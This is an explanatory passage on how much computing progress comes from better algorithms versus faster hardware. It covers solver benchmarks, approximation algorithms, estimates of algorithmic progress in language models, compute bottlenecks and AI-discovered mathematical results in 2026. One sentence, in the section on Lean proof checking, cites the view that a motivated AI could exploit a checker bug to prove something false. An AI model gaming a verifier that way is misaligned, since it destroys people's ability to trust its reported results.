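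Many plans also require whole numbers, since an airline can't send 2.4 aircraft to Madrid. Finding the best such plan is called integer programming, and it is NP-hard. A typical program first ignores the requirement and solves the linear problem. If the answer includes 2.4 aircraft, the program considers two cases, one with at most two aircraft and one with at least three, and solves each the same way. It can drop a case as soon as the linear answer is worse than a whole-number plan it has already found. Much of the progress comes from dropping cases earlier, for example by adding constraints that exclude fractional answers but no whole-number ones.

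Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found that hardware became about 20 times faster for linear and integer programming over the two decades. Better software added a factor of about 9 for linear programming and 50 for integer programming. Because the hardware and software factors multiply, the fair way to compare them is to count doublings. Hardware contributed 4.3 doublings, while software contributed 3.2 for linear programming and 5.6 for integer programming. Software therefore accounts for 42% of the doublings in linear programming and 57% in integer programming.

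Koch and colleagues warn that the results vary greatly between problems and considerably understate algorithmic progress. An average speedup can't include the many problems that the new programs solve within seconds but the old ones can't solve in any reasonable time.

Other estimates are much higher. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites one in which software improvements alone made integer programming 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015. That is a factor of about 1.8 a year, compared with 1.2 in Koch and colleagues' figures. Part of the difference may come from faster progress in the 1990s, and part from who did the measuring. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that Gurobi's chief executive designed and analysed a widely cited benchmark covering 21 years of CPLEX and Gurobi, and had an incentive to show large gains. But that benchmark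 also capped the length of each run, which made the old versions look better than they were.

### Swapping old and new solvers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran both old and new SAT solvers on both old and new computers. SAT is the problem of finding true/false values that make a logical formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things. A formula with n variables has 2^n possible combinations of values, and the problem is NP-hard.

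The old team consisted of three solvers from 1996 to 2003, and the new team of three from 2016 to 2019. Each solver ran on both a 467 MHz Pentium III computer from 1999 and a server from 2019. The solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems each team's solvers solved on average.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

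The new solvers on the old computer thus outperformed the old solvers on the new one, 94 problems to 80. Both teams solved 124 problems when counting every problem that at least one solver in the team solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

The table also shows why it is hard to divide the credit between the computer and the solvers. Replacing the old computer adds 27 solved problems with the old solvers but 97 with the new ones. Replacing the solvers adds 41 on the old computer and 111 on the new one. Of the total gain of 138 problems, 27 come from the new computer alone and 41 from the new solvers alone. The remaining 70 require both, so they cannot be credited to either one alone. The size of this joint gain depends on the mix of easy and hard problems in the test.

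Programs differ widely in how much they gain from newer hardware, which averages don't show. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which won a major contest in 2019, solved the most problems on the new computer (195) but the fewest of its team on the old one (77). Fichte and colleagues suspect that its design suits modern machines. A new method can therefore look worse than it is when tested on an old computer.

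The rules put the new hardware at a disadvantage by limiting each solver to one processor core and 512 megabytes of memory on either machine. But the choice of old solvers favoured hardware, because all three already used the biggest advance in SAT solving, which came in the late 1990s. Earlier solvers tried a value, followed its consequences and backed up when they hit a contradiction. Newer ones also work out which choices caused the contradiction and add a rule against that combination, so they don't repeat the mistake elsewhere. Two solvers of the earlier type, satz and SATO, solved only 9 and 19 problems on the 2019 computer, so better methods would have won easily if the old team had consisted of solvers like these.

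No swap can show whether anyone would have invented the new solvers without faster computers. Moravec, Brundage (*Modeling Progress in AI*, 2015) and Robin Hanson (*Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, Overcoming Bias) all suggest that faster computers help researchers find better algorithms. If so, algorithms for single processors should have improved more slowly after about 2005, when single processors stopped getting much faster.

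The evidence is mixed on whether faster computers lead to better algorithms. Linear programming fits the idea, since Gurobi's slides report little progress in its algorithms after 2004. But improvement in the textbook algorithms slowed after the 1970s, while processors were still speeding up rapidly, and many of those algorithms came from pencil-and-paper reasoning. Trial and error probably matters more for SAT solvers and integer programming, where developers test which combination of techniques works.

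### Grace's six domains

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace examined SAT, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems such as integer programming, and machine learning. Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, so algorithms would account for between a third and a half of the combined gains. This roughly agrees with Koch's and Fichte's results, though Grace calls the study a collection of "first glances" and some of its estimates are very uncertain. For example, the largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades while computing power rose 10,000-fold, and Grace couldn't tell how much of the growth was due to hardware.

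Grace warns that people tend to write about algorithms that have improved a lot, so their examples exaggerate the usual rate of improvement. Integer programming software doubled in speed each year in the data Grace found, but it had attracted attention because of those gains. SAT competitions are a fairer test because the organisers choose the problems in advance. Between 2007 and 2011, the time needed to solve the same practical and handcrafted problems fell by about 19% a year on nearly unchanged hardware.

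Solution times fell faster for harder problems, by 24% a year for those that had initially taken more than 100 seconds, compared with 9% for those that had taken less than a second. This resembles the pattern in Sherry and Thompson's survey and in lattice QCD, where new algorithms helped most with light quarks, which had needed the most computation.

### Accepting a small error

When every exact method is too slow, an approximation algorithm may be fast enough. Its answer can be inexact, but there is a proof of how large the error can be. Solving a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 stops exactly took 136 CPU-years. Li and colleagues describe an approximation algorithm that can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and never produces a tour more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest one.

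The algorithm, which Nicos Christofides described in 1976, guarantees this without computing the length of the shortest tour. The guarantee holds whenever a direct trip is never longer than a detour.

1. The program finds the shortest network of links that connects all the stops. This is shorter than the best tour, because a tour with one leg removed also connects all the stops.
2. Some stops now have an odd number of links. The program joins these stops in pairs, making the extra links as short as possible in total. They add at most half the length of the best tour. To see why, imagine a round trip through just these stops, in the order in which the best tour visits them. It is no longer than the best tour, and its alternate legs give two ways of pairing the stops, so the shorter of the two is at most half as long.
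3. Every stop now has an even number of links, so a traveller can use each link exactly once and end up back at the start. Skipping stops that the traveller has already visited gives a tour, and shortcuts can't make it longer.

In the worst case, the number of operations grows as the cube of the number of stops. For 100,000 stops, that is 10^15 operations, or several days' work for a single processor core, so a run can finish in a few minutes only if typical cases are much easier. For stops on a flat map, other algorithms can get as close to the shortest tour as the user wants in time proportional to the number of stops, though with large constant factors.

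When an approximation algorithm lets the user choose the error, a smaller error can require far more computation. Li and colleagues mention algorithms that take n^(1 + 1/ε) operations to get within a fraction ε of the best answer. With 1,000 items and an error of up to 50%, that is a billion operations. Reducing the error to 10% raises the count to 10^33, which would take LineShine 14 million years. Such an algorithm counts as polynomial for any fixed error, but it is useless to someone who needs a precise answer.

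Li and colleagues surveyed 118 textbook problems, nearly the same set as Sherry and Thompson's, and found that approximation has significantly improved the growth rate for only about a fifth of them, though the benefits can be huge where they exist. Between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard problems have a polynomial approximation algorithm. Approximation also raises the share of all problems that have an algorithm whose work grows only in proportion to n from 35% to 43%, which matters for very large data sets.

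They also calculated the speedup for three problem sizes and four levels of error. In every combination, 85% to 90% of the problems showed no noticeable gain. Allowing more error seldom helped. Most of the remaining problems gained enormously because their running time fell from exponential to polynomial.

Approximation helped with most of the problems that had usable approximation algorithms. Li and colleagues found no approximation algorithms for 60 of the 118 problems. Some of these have yes-or-no answers, which can't be slightly wrong, and others have attracted too little interest. For another 30, the known algorithms didn't solve a relevant version of the problem or lacked the necessary analysis. That left 28 problems with usable algorithms, and approximation helped with about a fifth of the 118, or about 24. Many of the other problems already have fast exact algorithms and hardly need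 approximation.

For some problems, though, even finding a good approximation is provably hard. Suppose a health service wants to build as few clinics as possible, with one near every village. A simple method keeps choosing the site that serves the most villages still without a clinic. For n villages, it builds about ln n times as many clinics as necessary in the worst case, or 14 times as many for a million villages. This is the set cover problem, and no polynomial-time method can guarantee a substantially better result unless P = NP.

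### What approximation algorithms suggest about AI

Neural networks also give approximate answers. Li and colleagues argue that if few textbook problems have approximation algorithms with guarantees, many of the functions that AI learns will probably lack guarantees too. AI could then be less robust than the algorithms it replaces.

They say this holds if textbook problems are representative of what people want AI to do. That is doubtful, because AlphaFold and GraphCast don't compete with fast exact algorithms for predicting proteins or the weather. The survey also counts the algorithms that people have found and analysed, and some may be missing because nobody has looked for them. Only the impossibility proofs, such as the one for set cover, apply to every method, including neural networks. These proofs concern the worst case, so a network could still do very well on a real health service's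 maps.

Still, Li and colleagues are right that good average results are not a guarantee. The weather model trained without strong tropical cyclones badly underestimated the strongest storms, and its ordinary forecasts would not have revealed the problem. SAT and integer programming solvers lack a different guarantee. They may take far too long, but their answers are correct when they finish, whereas a neural network of a fixed size always finishes on time but may give a wrong answer.

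Even without a guarantee that covers every answer a neural network might produce, a user can often check each answer separately. An integer programming solver stopped early reports the best plan it has found and a limit that no plan can beat. The user can compare the network's plan with that limit. If the solver proves that no delivery schedule costs less than $98,000 and the network proposes one for $100,000, the company knows that it could save at most 2% by looking further.

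## Separating compute from method in AI progress

A SAT solver from the 1990s still runs on a modern server, so researchers could test old and new solvers on both old and new machines. The same test is much harder in AI. Nobody has trained the language models of 2012 with the largest budgets of 2023, because the run would be expensive and the result useless. Researchers have to estimate how well such a model would have performed.

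Researchers usually express the benefit of a better method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise for the old method to match the new one. If the old method needs C operations to reach a certain error and the new one needs C/8, the gain is eight. Algorithmic progress is the growth of this gain over time or, equivalently, the fall in the compute needed for a fixed result.

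The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the target result. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, but about every three weeks for 88% accuracy.

### An estimate from 231 language models

The best-known figure for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law that includes the passage of time:

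error = A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is the time in years. The rates g and h describe how quickly better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given error halves every ln 2/(g + h) years. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. Their preferred one gives a halving time of 8.4 months, which means the compute needed falls by a factor of a little under three each year.

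From 2014 to 2023, their trend amounts to a gain of about 22,000-fold from better methods. (Later papers usually date this figure from 2012, when the data begin.) Training compute grew about a millionfold in the same nine years. Method therefore contributed 14 doublings and compute 20, so compute accounts for nearly 60% of the total doublings. When they instead calculated how much each factor had improved the models' predictions, compute's share was between 60% and 95%.

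Ho and colleagues treated the 22,000-fold figure with caution. No pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. In the published version, they gave a halving time of 2 to 22 months, or progress of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. They also warned that some improvements may help large models much more than small ones. Their formula can't represent this, because g and h are the same for models of every size.

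### Testing the changes one at a time

If methods really improved 22,000-fold, researchers should be able to find the changes responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for them by replacing components of a modern 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute the model then needed.

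Most changes produced less than a twofold gain. A better way of keeping the network's internal values from growing too large produced a 1.87-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding word positions produced a 1.44-fold gain. New schedules for training step size made almost no difference.

The gains also overlap. Reverting four components together increased the compute needed by only 1.33-fold, compared with the 3.55-fold expected if the separate gains multiplied. Moving from an LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017, to the modern Transformer gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold, where multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7-fold. The researchers suspect that reverting a single part does extra damage because the older version no longer suits the other parts, as a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T.

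Adding published estimates for changes the study didn't test, such as better training data, brings the total to about 76-fold. That still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### A lead that grows with compute

Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs at many sizes. After subtracting an assumed irreducible error of 1.9, they found that the remaining error was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093 for Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs.

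By these exponents, reducing the remaining error from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 98 times the compute with an LSTM and 27 times with a Transformer. The Transformer's compute advantage is 7.9-fold at 3.4, so it should be about 3.6 times as large at 2.5, which is close to the 29-fold advantage calculated from the fitted curves.

An improvement like this is scale-dependent, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain grows with the compute used. If the error falls as C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new one, the gain is proportional to C^(1 − a/b), where C is the old method's compute. For the change from the LSTM to the Transformer, 1 − a/b is 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C. If a and b are equal, the gain is the same at every level of compute. This was roughly true of the four smaller changes, since the Transformer without them had an error exponent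 of 0.089.

The other scale-dependent change was Hoffmann's rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text. Using it instead of Kaplan's earlier rule saves little compute for small models, but the savings increase as budgets grow.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly what a notable model used in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Doublings |
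|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 8.5 |
| Hoffmann's rule instead of Kaplan's | 3.7 times | 1.9 |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times | 1.4 |
| Total | 3,360 times | 11.7 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the doublings. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure. Better data and untested changes might explain the difference. For someone with only 10^16 operations, all the improvements together may give only a 20-fold gain. Hardware improves more than that in ten years, even if it doubles only every two years.

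### Why "compute or method?" has no single answer

Suppose a laboratory uses LSTMs and has just enough compute for a Transformer to reach the easier target. Switching to the Transformer would help as much as multiplying its compute by 7.9. Buying 27 times the compute and keeping the LSTM would give a gain of 27 times. Doing both would give a gain of 783 times (29 × 27), rather than 213 times (7.9 × 27), because switching gives a gain of 29 times at the larger amount of compute.

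Counting the switch first credits the method with a factor of 7.9 and compute with a factor of 99, while counting the purchase first credits the method with 29 and compute with 27. Both calculations are correct. Ho and colleagues average over such orders to calculate shares, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't settle which order is right.

Progress therefore can't be fully divided between compute and method, because most of the Transformer's benefit comes only with large amounts of compute, and compute helps much more with a Transformer. We can still ask what would have happened if only one had improved. By the fitted exponents, halving the reducible error takes about 31,000 times the compute with an LSTM and 1,700 times with a Transformer. If compute grew fivefold a year, that would take more than six years with the LSTM and less than five with the Transformer.

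The measured rate of progress also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Suppose a hypothetical company trains the same design every year, a mixture-of-experts Transformer that uses only some parts of its network for each token, with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before. Compared with an LSTM, the company's method seems to improve by 63% a year, because its lead grows with compute. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold, so by that comparison the rate of progress is zero. A forecaster who attributed the 63% to a steady supply of new ideas would wrongly expect it to continue if compute stopped growing.

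### How far to trust the estimates

These experiments were tiny by industry standards, with final runs that took three days on eight graphics chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTMs used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figures extrapolate their curve by about five powers of ten. Over that range, a small error in an exponent has a large effect. If the true gap between the exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930-fold, about twice the figure in the latest version.

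The estimates could err in either direction. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and a similar effort might have made large LSTMs look better. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain, whereas Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, growing with compute.

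An older finding, cited by Ho and colleagues, offers some support: a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute. The new curves give about 77-fold for 2017 budgets. The direction of the result therefore seems much more certain than its size.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a different weakness in Ho and colleagues' statistics. Companies run small experiments to learn how good their methods are before deciding how much compute and data to use. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, some of the methods' benefit will be attributed to the data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low. If good methods let companies use less data, the estimate will be too high. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when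 method quality and data use had a moderate positive correlation and 93% when the correlation was negative.

Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments that keep the method fixed give an exponent for data of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Because their method divides by this exponent, they may have overestimated progress by a factor of nine. If that factor applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months.

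Whitfill calls this a first pass because the exponents could differ for other reasons. For example, Ho and colleagues' main fit omits the irreducible error, which tends to make exponents look smaller. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, nevertheless calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Faster estimates from benchmarks

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind tried another approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. Among models that a company trained in the same way, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

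capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much compute improves capability, and b measures the quality of the method. Their estimates of k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

Estimating k within a family helps keep the method fixed, but each family has only four models. The estimated rate is 4-fold a year using LLaMA 2 and 20-fold using LLaMA 3.1, and the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. The central estimate rises to 9-fold for the models with the best methods rather than those with the highest capabilities. Using one k for every method also assumes that improvements don't depend on scale, which the researchers say they lacked the data to test.

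The highest estimates measure how quickly others can catch up with a known capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the least compute anyone had used to reach a given capability level fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, including gains from post-training, the training that follows pretraining.

Catching up can take less compute than leading because the newcomer can train on a stronger model's output. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of that model's training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. A high catch-up rate helps predict how soon a capability will spread, but it doesn't show how fast the leader could advance with a fixed amount of compute.

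Such comparisons can also produce absurd numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If compute efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve 244-million-fold in a year.

### Data, post-training and careful accounting

In the Epoch AI article, Anson Ho gives a personal best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho finds even this hard to reconcile with how little the models have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are both Transformers, released almost six years apart, so a tenfold annual rate implies a nearly millionfold gain between them.

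Better training data probably explains part of the measured progress. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions. Llama 2 would probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 correctly, but no benchmark includes such questions. Some of the measured progress therefore comes from choosing data that resemble the tests.

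Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, directly compared the effects of newer data and newer training recipes. They took one publicly known recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. With 10^19 operations, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

They describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding them predicts the benchmark scores well. But they report a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold gives about 44-fold. In terms of compute, the gains seem to overlap, much as the components did in Gundlach and colleagues' tests.

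The comparison starts after the Transformer was introduced. Patel and Han think later work on models mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, for example by keeping long training runs stable. This benefit hardly shows up in small experiments. Careful data filtering may also matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts that the Transformer made a huge difference but estimates that all later improvements to the core training method total less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes counts better data and more efficient use of the chips separately. As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 but cost $73 to train instead of about $43,000. This 600-fold saving could be the product of 6-fold from cheaper hardware,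 5-fold from the training method, 2.5-fold from more efficient use of the chips and 8-fold from better data. Byrnes chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that the account is possible.

Byrnes also suspects that company figures count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their speed that it can use drops from 60% to 40%, until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company may call that a 1.5-fold improvement in method, but an outsider who assumed 60% use all along has already counted the gain as added compute. Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, offers this as a possible reading of a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that methods improve about fourfold a year.

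The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What it covers | Estimated gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core training method since 2018, without data | 1.3 times |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data at 10^19 operations | 1.57 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining compared with an LSTM, at growing budgets | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining error, 2012 to 2023 | About 3 times |
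| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability of leading models | 6 times |
| Anson Ho's personal guess, in the Epoch AI article | All training, including post-training | 10 times |
| MIRI | Catching up with a known capability | 16 to 60 times |

Post-training is the largest gap in this evidence. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some benchmarks by as much as they would have with about ten times the compute. Companies publish too little about post-training compute to establish a reliable trend. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent too, because a model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reinforce its successes, but it found no conclusive test.

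### What would happen if compute stopped growing

If methods improved threefold a year regardless of compute, a laboratory with a fixed budget could train after five years as if it had 243 times the compute. At Byrnes's figure of 30% a year, improvements in the core training method would be worth less than four times the compute, plus any gain from better data. If the progress came entirely from an old invention whose advantage grows with compute, the laboratory would gain nothing.

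Forethought worked through this case with figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it did, but only 155-fold for someone who stayed at 10^18 operations. At that fixed scale, the halving time would be about 13 months instead of 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, which can happen only once.

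Scale dependence could also make a halt in compute growth less restrictive than the past suggests. Larger compute budgets may make new kinds of improvement possible, so a pause at today's level might leave researchers more to discover than a pause in 2017 would have, though the historical record is a poor guide to how much more.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a company can do with less compute than its rivals, though DeepSeek still had a lot. The model's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that the improvements that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale.

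These differences matter for proposals to slow AI down. One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10^24 operations. It would also restrict research on methods, because its designers assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Forethought argues that if most improvements need larger runs, the limit would work better than the designers expect and there would be less reason to restrict research. A policy that let training runs grow while holding back new methods would be harder to maintain, because by now even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM clearly enough for someone to notice.

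A slowdown in compute growth might also take time to affect AI progress. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) forecasts that compute growth will slow by around 2029 and that AI progress will slow perhaps two or three years later.

### Whether more researchers can replace experiments

Compute also limits how many ideas researchers can test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments and other work. If compute stopped growing, companies could still add researchers, including AI ones, but this would help only to the extent that labour can replace experiments.

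Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that research output depends equally on labour L and experimental compute E:

output = (½ × L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × E^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If labour rises a thousandfold and compute stays the same, output rises about 266-fold when σ is 2. When σ is 0.5, output only doubles, and no amount of extra labour could raise it further. When σ is close to zero, output hardly rises, just as extra drivers are useless without extra lorries.

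Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, for AI research and got opposite results from two models. In their basic model, labour and compute are strong substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ was close to zero, which makes the two strong complements. Cunningham and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models when AI can replace human researchers, leaves a full account of compute's roles to future work.

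The disagreement is largely about whether small experiments are enough to find better methods. They often seem not to be, because some improvements depend on scale. The Transformer's lead looks modest in a tiny model, and some future improvement might do worse than existing methods at that size. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher who saw many ideas work at small scale and fail at large scale. But researchers can train models of several sizes and compare how quickly each method improves with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues did. A skilled team might find large improvements that way without a frontier-sized run. Data filtering may need even less compute to test.

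AI that helps with AI research could keep progress accelerating without more human researchers or training compute, but only if it substituted for them especially well. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this feedback loop would require each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, although the figure has been rising.

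## Using computing power to find new methods

Raw calculation may fail on a problem when the computation it needs grows exponentially, but companies can also use compute to train AI, which may then find a better method. This is a broader and stronger version of the claim about compute, and it includes the idea that AI could speed up AI research. Better methods can bring enormous gains. For Poisson's equation on a grid of 1,024 cells a side, switching from elimination to multigrid gave as large a speedup as 60 years of hardware progress at the pace of Moore's law. In 2026, AI systems produced hundreds of new proofs and algorithms, enough to show what kinds of gains they bring.

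### Proposing, checking and revising

Automated searches for algorithms usually work in a loop. One program proposes a candidate, another checks it, and the first revises it. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, a language model rewrites parts of a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

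If a laboratory can check answers automatically, it can use more computing power to make many attempts at a problem and pick out the ones that succeed. If each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^m, which is 63% for 1,000 attempts and more than 99% for 5,000. Without a reliable check, someone would have to search through 5,000 plausible answers to find the about five that are right.

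Checking the parts of an answer can help even more. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and the AI gets each one right half the time. An attempt at the whole proof then succeeds about once in 10^30 tries. If a program checks each step before the AI moves on to the next, the AI needs two tries per step on average, or 200 in all. Real problems are harder, because a program can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof.

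In mathematics the checker is usually Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs as code. A small core program tests whether each step follows from the rules, so people only have to read the theorem's statement and definitions, however long the proof is. Lean has had bugs, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit one to prove something false. But he wrote that, as of 20 November, none of the several AI results that had needed to be retracted had a Lean certificate.

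### The algorithms and proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal model. One result is a faster way to multiply very large numbers.

The method taught in school for multiplying two n-digit numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes about n^2 operations. Faster methods use the Fourier transform, which converts a list of numbers into the strengths of the waves that add up to it. The program splits each number into a list of digits, transforms both lists, multiplies the matching entries, transforms the result back and carries the tens. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that on the order of n log n operations would be enough, and most experts thought no method could do better. *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, by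 Harvey and van der Hoeven, proved that this many operations are enough.

*What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) explains how OpenAI's algorithm keeps the same outline but speeds up the transform. The algorithm arranges the list in a box with many dimensions, whose lengths are different prime numbers. For example, a list of 15 entries becomes a 3 × 5 grid, and transforming the rows and then the columns transforms the whole list. The algorithm handles all the dimensions at the same time. Many of the steps then combine into a simpler operation, the Walsh transform, and the algorithm can do a huge batch of these with slightly less work than usual.

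The reduction in operations is tiny. OpenAI's version takes about n × (log n)^(1 − s) operations, where s is 1.6 × 10^−55. The website Big O Speedrun tracks attempts to improve on such results, and within six days its contributors had raised s to 1.6 × 10^−3. Even that would reduce the number of operations by only 0.6% for numbers a trillion bits long, ignoring constants.

Since the 1960s, the fastest known methods for computing the Fourier transform had taken n log n operations. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes OpenAI's proof on 24 November that it takes about n times the square root of log n. The result applies to methods that only add numbers and multiply them by constants, and it includes a proof that no such method can do substantially better.

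The same day, OpenAI solved two problems in linear programming. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts calls them the two big open problems in optimization. In linear programming, the plans that satisfy all the limits form a many-sided shape called a polyhedron, and the best plan is at one of its corners.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that any two corners of a polyhedron are connected by a path whose number of edges grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. The simplex method moves along these edges, so it can have a polynomial guarantee only if the conjecture is true. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls leading an online collaboration that tried to settle the question in 2010. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by constructing polyhedra whose shortest paths grow faster than any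 fixed power of the problem's size. According to Huiberts, the smallest of these polyhedra has about 10^(10^19) dimensions.

The other problem was to find a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Such an algorithm has a limit on its arithmetic steps that depends only on the number of variables and constraints, whereas Khachiyan's ellipsoid method may need more steps if the numbers in the problem have more digits. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial*, published by Natura in February 2026, proved that short routes exist between the corners of a polyhedron if they may leave its edges, and noted that an algorithm for finding such routes would solve the problem. OpenAI's model found a strongly polynomial algorithm nine months later.

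The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's AI, Claude, and released on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In its simplest version, it says that the number of primes up to n is close to what we would expect if each number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, with an error not much larger than √n. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by about 38,000. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, and a 76,000-line version followed five days later.

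### What the results cost and what people did

The computing cost of finding these results seems low. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens needed for an earlier set of ten solutions at roughly $2,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly $100 to $1,000 for each of the October results.

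Failed attempts raise the cost of each solution. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems in October and published results for 372. Leech and colleagues report that the model fully solved 63% of those 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, which is still less than a mathematician earns in a few months.

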